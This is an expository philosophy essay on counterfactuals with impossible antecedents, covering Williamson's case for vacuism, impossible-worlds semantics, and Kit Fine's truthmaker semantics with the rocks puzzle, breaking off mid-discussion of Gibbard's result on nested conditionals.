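# Kit Fine's Truthmaker Semantics and Counterfactuals with Impossible Antecedents

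## Whales as fish: the dispute over impossible antecedents

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", written A > C, where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. Most counterfactuals concern things that could have happened but did not, such as striking a match that stayed in its box. Others concern things that could not have happened. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* starts from two of these: "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is", and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is". Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. The two sentences seem to conflict, yet both are true on the standard theory of counterfactuals.

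Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true, and non-vacuism is the view that some are false. In 2012 Kit Fine proposed an account of counterfactuals that replaces the standard theory's whole worlds with states, which are parts of worlds (its raining here, for instance). The account also gives up a rule that the main argument for vacuism relies on. Adding impossible states to Fine's account can make some counterpossibles false, but non-vacuists had already achieved this by adding impossible worlds to the standard theory.

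### Possible worlds and similarity

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained counterfactuals by ranking possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. When we ask what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we ignore worlds where a wizard has made the glass indestructible and consider worlds that differ from ours in little besides the dropping. The ranking also explains why adding to an antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" may be true while "if she had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the most similar worlds where she strikes it without oxygen are less similar to ours than the most similar worlds where she strikes it.

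The truth condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) has two clauses. A > C is true if and only if either

- there is no accessible world where A is true, or
- some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any accessible world where A is true and C is false.

"Accessible" here means possible in whatever sense is relevant. If there are always some closest worlds where A is true, rather than an endless series of closer and closer ones, the condition simplifies to C being true at all of those closest worlds. Lewis, unlike Stalnaker, lets several worlds tie for closest.

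Let A be "whales are fish". A is true in no possible world, so the opening clause applies, and since it doesn't mention C, the counterfactual is true whatever C is. The clause has some justification, because "all the closest A-worlds are C-worlds" is false only if some closest A-world is not a C-world, and here there are no A-worlds. Logicians treat "every unicorn is gentle" as true for the same reason. Stalnaker gets the same result by adding an "absurd world" where every sentence is true, which counts as the closest world whenever the antecedent is impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, quotes Lewis's comment on such antecedents: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

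Vacuists can accept that counterpossibles are useful. Williamson imagines someone unsure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, who hears from a trusted friend, "If Plato had been identical with Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5." Since 2 + 2 could not be 5, the hearer can learn from this that Plato could not have been Socrates.

### The argument for vacuism

Williamson argues that vacuism follows from assumptions which nearly any theory built on possible worlds will share. This is a stronger defence than showing that it follows from the details of one theory. Here |A| is the set of possible worlds where A is true.

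1. The worlds where A > C is true depend only on |A| and |C|. In other words, there is some function f such that |A > C| = f(|A|, |C|).
2. Only what C does at worlds where A is true can matter, since the conditional concerns only what would hold if A held. So |A > C| = f(|A|, |A| ∩ |C|).
3. If A is impossible, |A| is the empty set ∅, and so is its overlap with |C|. Every counterpossible is then true at exactly the worlds f(∅, ∅), which means that all of them share one truth condition.
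4. A > A is true at every world, for any A, including an impossible one. So f(∅, ∅) is the set of all worlds.
5. Every counterpossible is therefore true at every world.

At the third step it is still open whether counterpossibles are all true or all false. The harmless-looking A > A decides it.

Williamson also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention worlds, which makes clearer that it depends on two premises. The first is that a conjunction counterfactually implies each of its parts, so if A and B were true, A would be true. The second is that if two sentences are necessarily equivalent, in that neither could be true without the other, they can replace each other inside a counterfactual. By the first premise, "if whales behaved just as they do and also did not, they would behave just as they do" is true. "Whales are fish" and "whales behave just as they do and also do not" are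 both impossible, so they are necessarily equivalent. By the second premise, "whales are fish" can therefore replace the contradiction, which gives "if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do". The same steps work for any consequent.

The argument's key premise is a form of Substitution, the rule that equivalent sentences can replace each other in a counterfactual without changing its truth value. The weaker form of the rule, which applies only to *logically* equivalent sentences, is enough for the argument to cover explicit contradictions, since these are all logically equivalent to each other. "Whales are fish" is not a logical contradiction, so the whale case needs the stronger form, which applies to *necessarily* equivalent sentences. Fine rejects even the weaker form, for reasons unrelated to impossible antecedents.

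Lewis had a shorter argument for the special case where the antecedent A is a contradiction. A contradiction logically implies every sentence, and whatever follows logically from what would be the case would also be the case. Since A > A is true, A > C must be true for any C. This argument relies on the premise that counterfactual consequences are closed under logic, which a non-vacuist will also want to reject.

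Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, reject closure. They point out that, given closure and classical logic, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining, which they think is plainly wrong. They do not answer Williamson's opening arguments one by one, but remark in a footnote that those arguments assume principles obviously at odds with the intuitions behind non-vacuism. The remark is fair, but it does not settle the dispute, since each side thinks the other starts from a mistake. Much then depends on how far we can trust the intuitions.

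### Are the intuitions a mistake?

The best-known example comes from Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square of the same area as a given circle, which is impossible. Consider the sick children who were then living in the Andes. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, they would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have cared. For a vacuist, both conditionals are true.

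Williamson accepts that the second seems false and offers an explanation. People assess A > C by supposing A, asking whether C holds under that supposition, and applying the verdict to the whole conditional. This leads to a rule of thumb that anyone who accepts one of A > C and A > not-C should reject the other. The rule works when A is possible, as most antecedents in ordinary life are. It fails with the sick children, because people correctly accept that the children would not have cared, and then reject the opposite without asking whether Hobbes could have succeeded.

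There is independent reason to think the rule of thumb can fail. Suppose that p is the largest prime number, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. No prime up to p divides p! + 1 evenly, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime, whereas the rule of thumb would require them to reject one of the conditionals.

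Williamson adds a case where the rule plausibly misleads. "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false, because no two neighbouring numbers are both multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and hence so would 290. This argument is sound arithmetic and only slightly longer than the first. On Williamson's view, the counterfactual seems false and its opposite seems true only because we reach the conclusion that 290 would not be divisible by 3 sooner than the conclusion that it would.

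Berto and colleagues reply with two pairs of conditionals, all of which start from the supposition that it is both raining and not raining. The consequents of the rain pair are "it would be raining" and "it would not be raining", and those of the Tuesday pair are "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday". Both rain conditionals seem true and both Tuesday conditionals seem false, but the rule of thumb predicts neither pattern. Williamson has an answer about the rain pair, since people can override the rule when they stop to think, as the mathematicians do. Kocurek observes that this makes it hard to see what could count against the account. The Tuesday pair is harder for Williamson to explain, because the rule leads people to judge a conditional false only if they have already accepted the opposite one, and here nobody has. He might appeal to the wider habit of supposing and checking,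 and say that people who find no support for Tuesday or for its negation will accept neither conditional. But that would not explain why people judge both conditionals false, which is stronger than declining to accept them.

Byrne (2023), in *How people think about the truth of hypothetical impossibilities*, asked participants to judge such conditionals and their opposites on separate trials. When participants knew the relevant facts, they tended to call one version true, such as "if people were made of steel, they would not bruise easily", and its opposite false. When they did not know the facts, as with "if Plato were identical to Timaeus, he would have a small nose", they often said that each version could be true. For conditionals such as "if houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would be noisy", they tended to call both versions false. When 46 participants rated truth on a scale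 from 0 to 100, the most common ratings for the two versions were 100 and 0 for the steel type, 40 and 40 for the Plato type, and 0 and 0 for the spaghetti type.

Byrne takes the results as evidence against Williamson's rule, but they are less clear evidence than they seem. Someone who doesn't know how big Timaeus's nose was can say that either conditional *could* be true while believing that exactly one of them is, and "both true" answers became much rarer when people were asked which conditionals *are* true. The "both false" answers were less affected by this change. But three of the four items of that type concern things that do not exist, such as the engines of houses or the horns of mice, and people may call a sentence false for that reason alone. The Tuesday pair doesn't have this flaw, so it is better evidence.

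### Adding impossible worlds

If the intuitions are sound, the smallest repair to the Lewis–Stalnaker theory is to keep its account of similarity and drop the restriction to possible worlds. Nolan proposed this in 1997, crediting Stephen Read and Richard Routley with earlier versions. Nolan supposes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. An impossible world can be an abstract object, such as a set of sentences, so believing in one does not mean believing that a contradiction holds anywhere. A world just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close to ours, while the world where every proposition is true is about as remote as a world could be. In the closest worlds where Hobbes succeeds, the sick children do not care, so "they would have cared" is false on this theory.

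Berto and colleagues give a simple formal version. At a possible world, the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts in the usual way. At an impossible world, even a complex sentence receives its truth value directly, so "A and B" can be true there while A is not. A > C is true at a possible world if C is true at all the worlds, possible or not, that are relevantly like it except that A holds. Two worlds are enough to refute vacuism, the actual world and an impossible world where whales are fish and behave differently. If the impossible world is the only one relevant to the antecedent, then "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is" is false.

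Williamson's most forceful objection to this repair concerns the proof about primes. If impossible worlds need not obey arithmetic, why should p! + 1 be prime in the closest world where p is the largest prime? Berto and colleagues answer that context settles which facts to hold fixed. People hold arithmetic fixed during a proof, which makes the conditionals true, but not when discussing whether the numbers might run out. Ordinary counterfactuals already require some such flexibility, because whether Caesar would have used catapults or the atom bomb in Korea depends on what one holds fixed. Williamson finds it suspicious that the proof is so hard to hear as unsound in *any* context. Kocurek judges both sides' accounts of these proofs reasonable but incomplete, which seems right.

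Impossible antecedents also weaken the logic of counterfactuals, because for almost any law, one can choose an antecedent on which it fails. Kocurek takes the rule that lets one infer "X" from "X and Y", and supposes that it had failed in every instance. Even if Priya and Quinn would both be sad in that case, it does not obviously follow that Priya would be sad, since the antecedent takes away the step from "both" to "Priya". Nolan accepts that hardly any general laws hold. Others try to keep more of them, and formal work continues; *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent example.

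One way to limit failures of Substitution is to require that every possible world be closer to ours than any impossible one. Nolan is tempted by this requirement but isn't sure of it. If it holds, the closest worlds where a possible antecedent is true are all possible worlds, so necessarily equivalent possible antecedents have the same closest worlds. Substitution then fails for counterpossibles and holds everywhere else. Williamson objects to a conditional that behaves differently for possible and impossible antecedents, and asks how speakers could have come to use anything so odd. His objection would lose much of its force if Substitution already failed for possible antecedents.

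## An infinite row of rocks: Fine's argument and truth condition

Fine argued against Substitution in two 2012 papers, *A Difficulty for the Possible Worlds Analysis of Counterfactuals* and *Counterfactuals Without Possible Worlds*. His argument uses a puzzle about rocks falling over and doesn't involve impossible antecedents. The second paper opens by listing impossible antecedents among the "familiar difficulties" for possible worlds semantics (quoted in Corazzon, *Kit Fine. Annotated Bibliography (Fourth Part)*). But Fine adds that it is unclear how seriously to take these difficulties, because people might dispute the intuitions or dismiss the cases as peripheral.

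### The puzzle

Infinitely many rocks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, stand in a row, and none of them falls. If rock n fell, it would knock over the next rock, and so on, until every later rock had fallen. The earlier rocks would stay up, since nothing would have pushed them. Bacon (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, retells the puzzle with balls balanced on an endless slope.

All this seems harmless, and so does the assumption that some rock could fall without absurdity. But these assumptions are jointly inconsistent given Substitution and three other rules:

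- Disjunction: from A > C and B > C, infer (A or B) > C. The argument below also needs this for infinitely many antecedents.
- Transitivity: from A > B and (A and B) > C, infer A > C.
- Infinitary Conjunction: from A > C₁, A > C₂, A > C₃ and so on, infer A > (C₁ and C₂ and C₃ and …).

Transitivity in this form is weaker than the rule that chains A > B and B > C into A > C. Bacon gives a counterexample to chaining. If I went to the Arctic I would put on my coat, and if I put on my coat I would get warm, but it doesn't follow that I would get warm if I went to the Arctic. The weaker rule requires the premise that I would get warm if I went to the Arctic *and* put on my coat, which is false.

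Let Fₙ be "rock n falls", let F be "some rock falls", and let G be "some rock after n falls".

1. F > G. Whichever rock fell, some rock after n would fall, so Disjunction gives the result.
2. G > not-Fₙ. If rock n + 1 fell, rock n would not, and the same goes for rock n + 2 and all the others after n. Disjunction combines these.
3. (F and G) > not-Fₙ. If some rock after n falls then some rock falls, so "F and G" is logically equivalent to G, and Substitution applies.
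4. F > not-Fₙ. This follows from steps 1 and 3 by Transitivity.
5. Since n could be any number, Infinitary Conjunction gives "if some rock fell, no rock would fall".

Fine's own proof is more economical in one respect. According to Bacon, it uses Disjunction only for antecedents that logically exclude each other.

Lewis's theory can avoid the last step. Suppose that the further along the row the falling starts, the closer the world is to ours. Then there is no closest world where some rock falls, because there is always a closer one where the falling starts later. Every counterfactual of the form in step 4 is true, and Infinitary Conjunction fails. But this is hardly an improvement, since it means that, for each rock, that rock would have stayed up if some rock had fallen. Bacon makes this complaint about parallel puzzles and concludes that the mistake must come before the last step. Fine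 defends the infinite rule on more general grounds. He argues that we can combine two consequents because the logical consequences of what would be the case would also be the case, and that the same principle justifies combining infinitely many. Non-vacuists reject this closure principle for impossible antecedents, but the antecedent here, that some rock falls, is possible.

### States and their outcomes

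Fine keeps the other rules, with a qualification about Disjunction, and gives up Substitution. To explain how Substitution could fail, he needs to distinguish "F and G" from G. He can do this with states, but not with sets of possible worlds.

A state exactly verifies a sentence if it makes the sentence true and is wholly relevant to it. The state of rock 5 falling exactly verifies "rock 5 falls". The fusion of that state with rain in Paris does not, because the rain is irrelevant, but it contains an exact verifier and so counts as an inexact verifier. States can also falsify sentences. Embry (2014), in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, sets out Fine's rules for complex sentences:

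- A state exactly verifies "not A" if and only if it falsifies A, and falsifies "not A" if and only if it exactly verifies A.
- A state exactly verifies "A and B" if and only if it is a fusion s ⊔ t, where s exactly verifies A and t exactly verifies B. It falsifies "A and B" if and only if it falsifies A, falsifies B, or is a fusion of a falsifier of A and a falsifier of B.
- A state exactly verifies "A or B" if and only if it exactly verifies A, exactly verifies B, or exactly verifies "A and B". It falsifies "A or B" if and only if it is a fusion of a falsifier of A and a falsifier of B.

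In Embry's presentation, two states have a fusion only if they could obtain together, so no state verifies "it is raining and it is not raining".

The remaining ingredient is a relation between two states and a world, written t →w u, which means that u is a possible outcome of imposing t on w. Fine's truth condition is then:

A > C is true at w if and only if, for every exact verifier t of A and every state u such that t →w u, u inexactly verifies C.

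Outcomes have to verify C inexactly because they usually contain much besides what C is about. An outcome also contains the imposed state, so A > A is true. The world w matters because it determines what stays fixed. As Embry explains, "if I had let go, Sue would have fallen" depends on causal features of the actual world, without which she might have floated away. But outcomes need not be effects. If Johnny had a child, his brother would be an uncle, but the child would not *cause* that in the way that one rock topples another.

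Step 3 of the puzzle, "(F and G) > not-Fₙ", is false. Rock n falling verifies F and rock n + 1 falling verifies G, so the fusion of the two exactly verifies "F and G", and rock n falls in any outcome of imposing that fusion. But step 2 is true, because G's exact verifiers consist only of rocks after n falling, and rock n stays up in their outcomes. The puzzle derives step 3 from step 2 by Substitution.

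The unwanted result at step 4 is also false, since rock n falling is one way for some rock to fall. "If some rock fell, rock n would fall" is false too, because the first rock to fall might be further along the row. Fine's condition therefore doesn't pick out any rock as the one that would have fallen first, which seems right.

The same mechanism works in a finite case. In Embry's example, Sue would get better if she took her pills. "Sue takes her pills" is logically equivalent to "Sue takes her pills and the cyanide, or her pills and not the cyanide", but her taking both exactly verifies only the longer sentence. So the counterfactual with the longer antecedent is false, which matches how it sounds.

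### What counts as a way for "A or B" to be true

The clause for "or" is inclusive, meaning that a fusion of a verifier of A and a verifier of B also verifies "A or B". This causes a problem in Bacon's example of John and Mary, who each enliven any party but are hostile exes. If John came, everyone would have a good time, and likewise if Mary came, but if both came, the party would be a disaster. Both coming is one way for "John or Mary comes" to be true, so on Fine's condition it is false that everyone would have a good time if John or Mary came. Embry lists Disjunction without qualification among the rules that Fine's semantics preserves, but with the inclusive clause, the rule needs either the further premise (A and B) > C or antecedents that exclude each other.

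The rocks argument still works after this correction. If several rocks after n fell together, rock n would still stand, and if several rocks anywhere in the row fell together, some rock after n would still fall. These extra premises are true, so Substitution is still the principle at fault.

In later work Fine let only the verifiers of A and the verifiers of B verify "A or B". Disjunction then holds without restriction, but joining a sentence to itself with "and" can change what verifies it. John and Mary both coming doesn't verify "John or Mary comes", but it does verify "John or Mary comes, and John or Mary comes", because John's coming verifies the first half and Mary's coming verifies the second. Suppose the party would go well if either came alone but not if both did. Then it would go well if John or Mary came, but not if John or Mary came and John or Mary came. Bacon calls this radical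 and points out that nobody has a convincing example in which repetition makes such a difference.

Bacon also proves that anyone who wants two attractive rules, Disjunction and Simplification, must accept some drawback of this kind. Simplification infers both A > C and B > C from (A or B) > C. Disjunction takes us from A > C and B > C to (A or B) > C. We can then repeat the antecedent, giving "(A or B) and (A or B)", and multiply it out as in algebra. One of the resulting disjuncts is "A and B", so Simplification gives (A and B) > C. This is a bad result, because I might have a pleasant time if I drank this hot drink, and a pleasant time if I rode this roller coaster, but not if I did both.

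Bacon finds it a little unprincipled that Fine's 2012 theory accepts Disjunction only for incompatible antecedents. But the inclusive clause explains the restriction, since incompatible antecedents have no joint verifier that could make Disjunction fail. The party example gives an independent reason for the restriction, so the 2012 clause seems the better choice.

### A hundred feet of snow

Fine requires a counterfactual to hold for every way in which its antecedent might be true, a principle he calls the Universal Realizability of the Antecedent. This explains well why "if Sue were to take her pills or the cyanide, she would get better" sounds false even if she would be far more likely to take the pills. Embry objects that the requirement is too strong for antecedents that contain no "or".

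Suppose someone says, "If it had snowed yesterday, I would have gone skiing." One way for it to snow is for it to snow 100 feet, and in that case the speaker would have stayed at home. The counterfactual is therefore false on Fine's condition, though most people would accept it. "If Sue were to take some of these pills, she would get better" is also false on this condition, because taking 25 of them would not help her. The objection applies to nearly every ordinary counterfactual, since nearly every antecedent could be true in some bizarre way.

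One of several repairs Embry considers is to require only that *some* verifier of the antecedent lead to the consequent. This would make "I would have gone skiing" true, but it would also make "I would not have gone skiing" true, because of the 100-foot case. Together, the two imply that the speaker would have both gone and not gone.

Another repair brings back similarity, and looks only at outcomes in the closest world where a state verifies the antecedent. The closest snowy world has a normal amount of snow. But sometimes there is no closest world, as with a line one inch long and the supposition that it is longer. Embry then tries two ways of covering such cases:

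- Lewis's truth condition, adapted to outcomes, does not need a closest world, but it gives up Infinitary Conjunction. For any particular excess, the line would not have exceeded one inch by that much, yet it would have exceeded it by something.
- A method that Fine himself had described for possible worlds asks, when there is no closest world, that the consequent hold at *all* the worlds where the antecedent is true. This gives up Disjunction.

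Disjunction fails in the following case. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be an endless series of worlds, each closer to ours than the last. Let A be true at w₁ and w₂ only, and let B and C each be true at every world in the series except w₁. The closest A-world is w₂, where C is true, so A > C is true. There is no closest B-world, but C is true at every B-world, so B > C is true. "A or B" is true at every world in the series, so it has no closest world either, and C is false at w₁. So (A or B) > C is false, although both premises are true.

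Fine's argument against Substitution used both of these rules. Embry concludes that if we have to reject one of them anyway, we might as well keep Substitution and possible worlds. That would follow if similarity were the only way to set the 100 feet aside, but it is doubtful that it is.

McHugh (2023), in *Causation and Modality*, notes that Fine might reply that people who accept the skiing counterfactual do not regard 100 feet of snow as genuinely possible. This reply would need an account of which possibilities count. It also can't simply declare that 100 feet of snow has no possible outcome at our world, because then "if it had snowed 100 feet, I would have gone skiing" would be true by default, as there would be no outcome where the speaker stays at home. Whatever excludes the 100 feet has to depend on the antecedent, but whether t →w u holds depends only on the states t and u and the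 world w.

McHugh's own account has this dependence. When people suppose that it snowed, they vary only the facts relevant to whether it snowed, such as the temperature being above freezing. They keep fixed the fact that the clouds held too little water for 100 feet of snow. McHugh tests this with a case where meteorologists find that the clouds held so much water that any snowfall would have reached 100 feet. The speaker should then no longer say "if it had snowed, I would have gone skiing", and people's judgments seem to change in this way. The pills example works the same way if Sue wants to follow her doctor's instructions, because that wish stays fixed when we suppose that she takes some.

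Some antecedents with "or" also violate Universal Realizability. "If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis" can be a sensible remark about Spain's sympathies in the Second World War, but it does not imply that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. McHugh explains the more usual pattern, as with the pills and the cyanide, by how people interpret "or". People normally take "You may have cake or ice cream" to mean that each is allowed, and on this view they normally take a counterfactual with "or" in its antecedent to convey one counterfactual for each option.

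These cases are strong evidence against the truth condition as Fine stated it, but weaker evidence against the rocks argument, which does not assume Universal Realizability. A theory that selects among the verifiers of an antecedent would still have to reject one of the argument's steps.

### Keeping Substitution instead

Bacon instead rejects Disjunction, partly because of a finite case that counts against Transitivity. Two balls, A and B, are balanced at opposite ends of a half-pipe. If A toppled, it would roll across and topple B. If A and B toppled, they would collide in the middle. By Transitivity, if A toppled, they would collide in the middle. This is false, because B would still be on its perch when A arrived.

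Fine could answer by appealing to the condition on outcomes that secures Transitivity in his framework. If u is a possible outcome of t, and s is part of u, then u is also a possible outcome of t ⊔ s. So A toppling and then knocking B over is one possible outcome of both toppling, and in that outcome there is no collision in the middle. On this view the second premise is false, and people accept it because they imagine the balls toppling independently. This answer is defensible, but it requires explaining away a judgment about which ball moves first, and the rocks puzzle relies on judgments of the same kind.

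Anyone who accepts Bacon's verdict on the half-pipe and wants to keep Substitution must give up Disjunction, because the two rules together yield Transitivity. Suppose that (A and B) > C. Then "either not-B or C" would be true if A and B were true, and it would trivially be true if A and not-B were true. By Disjunction and Substitution, A > (not-B or C). Adding A > B gives A > C.

Bacon replaces similarity with the picture of a random draw. A > C is true if C holds at a world drawn from the accessible worlds where A is true. If A is actually true, the draw must pick the actual world. The draw for "A or B" is separate from the draws for A and for B and may pick a different world, so Disjunction can fail even when A and B exclude each other. On this view, if some rock had fallen, there would have been a first one to fall, but which one is a matter of chance or indeterminate.

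Bacon applies this to an older puzzle by José Benardete. A man intends to walk a mile, and infinitely many gods intend to stop him. One will block him at the half-mile mark if he passes the quarter-mile mark, another at the quarter-mile mark if he passes the eighth-mile mark, and so on. It seems possible for the gods to have these intentions, yet the rules used in the argument about the rocks imply that they cannot all have them if it is possible for the man to move at all. On Bacon's view, they can all have them. If the man had got any distance, infinitely many gods would have failed, and which ones is a matter of chance.

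But keeping Substitution has an awkward consequence here. To pass the half-mile mark the man must first pass the quarter-mile mark, so "he passes the quarter-mile mark" is equivalent to "he passes the quarter-mile mark or the half-mile mark". If he passed the quarter-mile mark, he would not pass the half-mile mark. By Substitution, if he passed the quarter-mile mark or the half-mile mark, he would not pass the half-mile mark. That sounds wrong, and Fine's condition makes it false. Bacon's general explanation for such cases is that a needless "or" draws attention to a possibility that people would otherwise ignore. That may be right, but it has to account for a great many examples that Fine's semantics predicts.

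Bacon also objects that Fine leaves the central notion, imposing a change on a world, largely unexplained, so the theory can't be applied to cases mechanically. The verdicts about the rocks above do rely on common sense about what would knock over what. *Counterfactual Worlds* (Brast-McKie 2025) extends Fine's framework in a way that addresses this. The theory starts with states, the relation of part to whole, times, and a "task" relation that records which states can pass into which others. Brast-McKie builds possible worlds from these and compares them at a single time, ignoring what happens before and after it. The comparison uses only parthood and possibility, with no primitive relation of similarity or imposition. The semantics is still hyperintensional, meaning it can distinguish sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, and a model-checking program implements it.

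## Contradictions and false mathematics: what impossible states add

Williamson's argument for vacuism depends on Substitution, so anyone persuaded by the rocks example can reject the argument. But rejecting it doesn't make any counterpossible false, and Fine's 2012 truth condition agrees with vacuism. That condition depends only on the outcomes of the antecedent's exact verifiers. In the version that Embry sets out in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, incompatible states have no fusion, so "it is raining and it is not raining" has no verifier. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be snowing" is therefore vacuously true, as it is for Lewis. "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is" is true for the same reason, since no part of any possible world makes whales fish.

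For a counterpossible A > C to be false at a world w, three conditions have to hold:

1. A has an exact verifier t.
2. Imposing t on w has at least one outcome.
3. At least one such outcome does not inexactly verify C.

The third condition includes the other two, but it helps to separate them because a theory can fail to meet any of the three. The 2012 theory fails to meet the first. This is not a serious flaw, since the paper left open whether impossible antecedents matter much.

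### Making room for the impossible

Later versions of the semantics meet the first condition. Jago explains in *Truthmaker Semantics in Linguistics* that they usually let any states fuse, "even if the result is an impossible state". The possible states are a subset of all the states, and every part of a possible state is possible. In Jago's models, each simple sentence has at least one verifier and one falsifier, so every sentence built from these with "not", "and" and "or" has a verifier too. "Not A" swaps the verifiers and falsifiers of A, and any verifier of A can fuse with any verifier of B to verify "A and B".

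Fine argued for this larger collection of states in *Constructing the Impossible* (2021), whose opening Corazzon reprints. He compares adding impossible states to extending the rational numbers to the real numbers. The rational numbers whose squares are less than 2 have no least upper bound among the rationals, but they have one among the reals, √2. Similarly, rain and the absence of rain have no fusion among the possible states, but they have one in the larger collection. Fine thinks that the ease of extending the states this way counts in favour of truthmaker semantics. He admits he was "slow to appreciate" the case for letting the impossible into semantics at all.

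Berto (2026), in *Impossible worlds are here to stay*, replies that Fine's theory already contains impossible worlds, because the literature uses that term for any representation of an absolute impossibility. This seems right about how the term is used. An impossible world need not settle every question, so a small state can count as one. But Fine's states have parts and fusions, and this structure affects which counterpossibles are true.

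### Rain and no rain

Let r be the state of its raining and n the state of its not raining. Their fusion, r ⊔ n, exactly verifies "it is raining and it is not raining", so the first condition holds.

The second condition requires r ⊔ n to have an outcome. An outcome contains the state imposed, and a possible state has no impossible parts, so every outcome of r ⊔ n is impossible. If we admitted impossible states as verifiers but allowed only possible outcomes, r ⊔ n would have no outcomes, and the snow counterfactual would again be vacuously true.

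Allowing impossible outcomes doesn't guarantee that the third condition holds. The fusion of all states contains a verifier for every sentence, much like Stalnaker's absurd world. If it were the only outcome of r ⊔ n, every counterfactual with this antecedent would be true. The snow counterfactual is false only if there is some outcome that contains less, such as r ⊔ n together with the rest of a mild day on which no snow falls.

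Given an outcome of this kind, the theory accounts for the judgments that Berto and colleagues used against Williamson. Every outcome contains both r and n, so "it would be raining" and "it would not be raining" are both true. If the outcome leaves the day of the week open, "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday" are both false. If today is Tuesday and we hold the day fixed, "it would be Tuesday" becomes true, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

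The rain verdicts hold because, on this theory, a conjunction counterfactually implies each of its conjuncts. This is one of the two premises of Williamson's argument, and only the other, Substitution, fails. Impossible worlds that assign truth values directly to complex sentences do not guarantee even the conjunction premise. More generally, the consequences of a supposition are closed under first-degree entailment, a weak logic that Jago identifies as the logic of inexact verification in the basic models. In this logic, "A and B" implies A, but a contradiction does not imply everything, so Lewis's short argument for vacuism also fails.

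The structure that produces these verdicts also limits which suppositions the theory can handle. In Kocurek's case of Priya and Quinn, we suppose that "X and Y" no longer implies "X". But on Fine's clauses, any outcome that verifies "Priya and Quinn are sad" contains a verifier of "Priya is sad", so the inference is still valid. This gives people who want to reason about failures of logic itself a reason to prefer impossible worlds, which have less structure.

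### Squaring the circle

"Hobbes secretly squared the circle" is impossible without being an explicit contradiction, so it is less obvious what its verifier would be. A formal model can simply assign it one, but we can also describe one. A square with the same area as a circle of radius 1 has sides of length √π, and no finite series of steps with ruler and compass produces a line of that length from the radius. The verifier can be the impossible fusion of two states that are each possible, Hobbes's drawing a line by some such series of steps and that line's being √π long.

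If some outcome of this state leaves Nolan's sick children as they were, it is false that they would have cared. "They would not have cared" must meet a much stronger condition to be true: *every* outcome of *every* verifier has to include their not caring. But Hobbes might have squared the circle secretly in a hut in the Andes and kept a sick child awake. Embry's objection about the 100 feet of snow therefore applies to impossible antecedents too, and admitting impossible states does not answer it.

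Pure mathematics is harder, because "1 + 1 = 3" doesn't divide so easily into possible parts. Silva (2024), in *What the States of Truthmaker Semantics Could (Not) Be*, considers the suggestion that the empty state, which is part of every state, verifies all the truths of pure mathematics. A state that verified "1 + 1 = 3" would then contain a verifier of "1 + 1 = 2", which Silva finds intuitively wrong. The suggestion would also make "if 1 + 1 were 3, 1 + 1 would be 2" true. More generally, every mathematical truth would remain true under every supposition, and a supposition could only add falsehoods alongside the truths. This works for the proof that there is no largest prime, which relies on the rest of arithmetic staying in place, but not for working out which other truths would fail if one piece of arithmetic were different.

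If mathematical truths have more specific verifiers, we need to explain why the outcomes contain the right ones. For the proof to work, every outcome of p's being the largest prime must verify both "p! + 1 is prime" and "p! + 1 is composite". If we required outcomes to include everything that follows classically from what they contain, the only outcome would be the fusion of all states, because everything follows classically from a contradiction. Every counterfactual with this antecedent would then be true. The outcomes must therefore be closed under some steps of mathematical reasoning but not others. Williamson raised the same difficulty for impossible worlds, and the reply that context determines what to hold fixed is no better or worse here.

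### Impossible ways for something possible to be true

A sentence that could be true may still have impossible verifiers. For example, one verifier of "Ann or Bob came, and Ann did not come" is the fusion of Bob's coming and Ann's not coming. Ann's coming also verifies the first half, so the impossible fusion of Ann's coming and Ann's not coming is another verifier.

This causes trouble for the counterfactual "If Ann or Bob had come and Ann had not, Bob would have come," which sounds trivially true. Fine's condition applies to every exact verifier of the antecedent, including the contradictory fusion of Ann's coming and her not coming. If that state has an outcome in which Bob stays at home, the counterfactual is false. On the 2012 theory it is true, because there is no such fusion. Adding impossible states can therefore change the verdicts on counterfactuals with possible antecedents, as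 well as on counterpossibles.

The natural repair is to ignore a sentence's impossible verifiers whenever it has possible ones, much as Nolan was inclined to treat every possible world as closer to ours than any impossible one. This makes Bob's counterfactual true, but it conflicts with a feature that Fine has since presented as a main attraction of his approach.

### Suppositions within suppositions

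The Oxford Socratic Society hosted a debate between Fine and Williamson on 3 March 2026 (Fine and Williamson 2026, *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*). Part of it concerns counterfactuals whose consequents are themselves counterfactuals. Fine's example is that if Mary were at the party then, if Bill were also there, the party would be a failure. He wants to be able to form such sentences and to reduce each one to an unnested counterfactual, so that "if P, then if Q, R" becomes "if P and Q, R". He says that truthmaker semantics, unlike possible worlds semantics, allows both.

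There is a well-known reason to be wary of this reduction. In *Introduction to Conditionals, Paradox, and Probability*, the volume that contains Fine's 2021 chapter, Walters describes Allan Gibbard's 1981 result that if the two forms are equivalent, a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. A version of the argument for counterfactuals begins by supposing that nobody struck a certain match.

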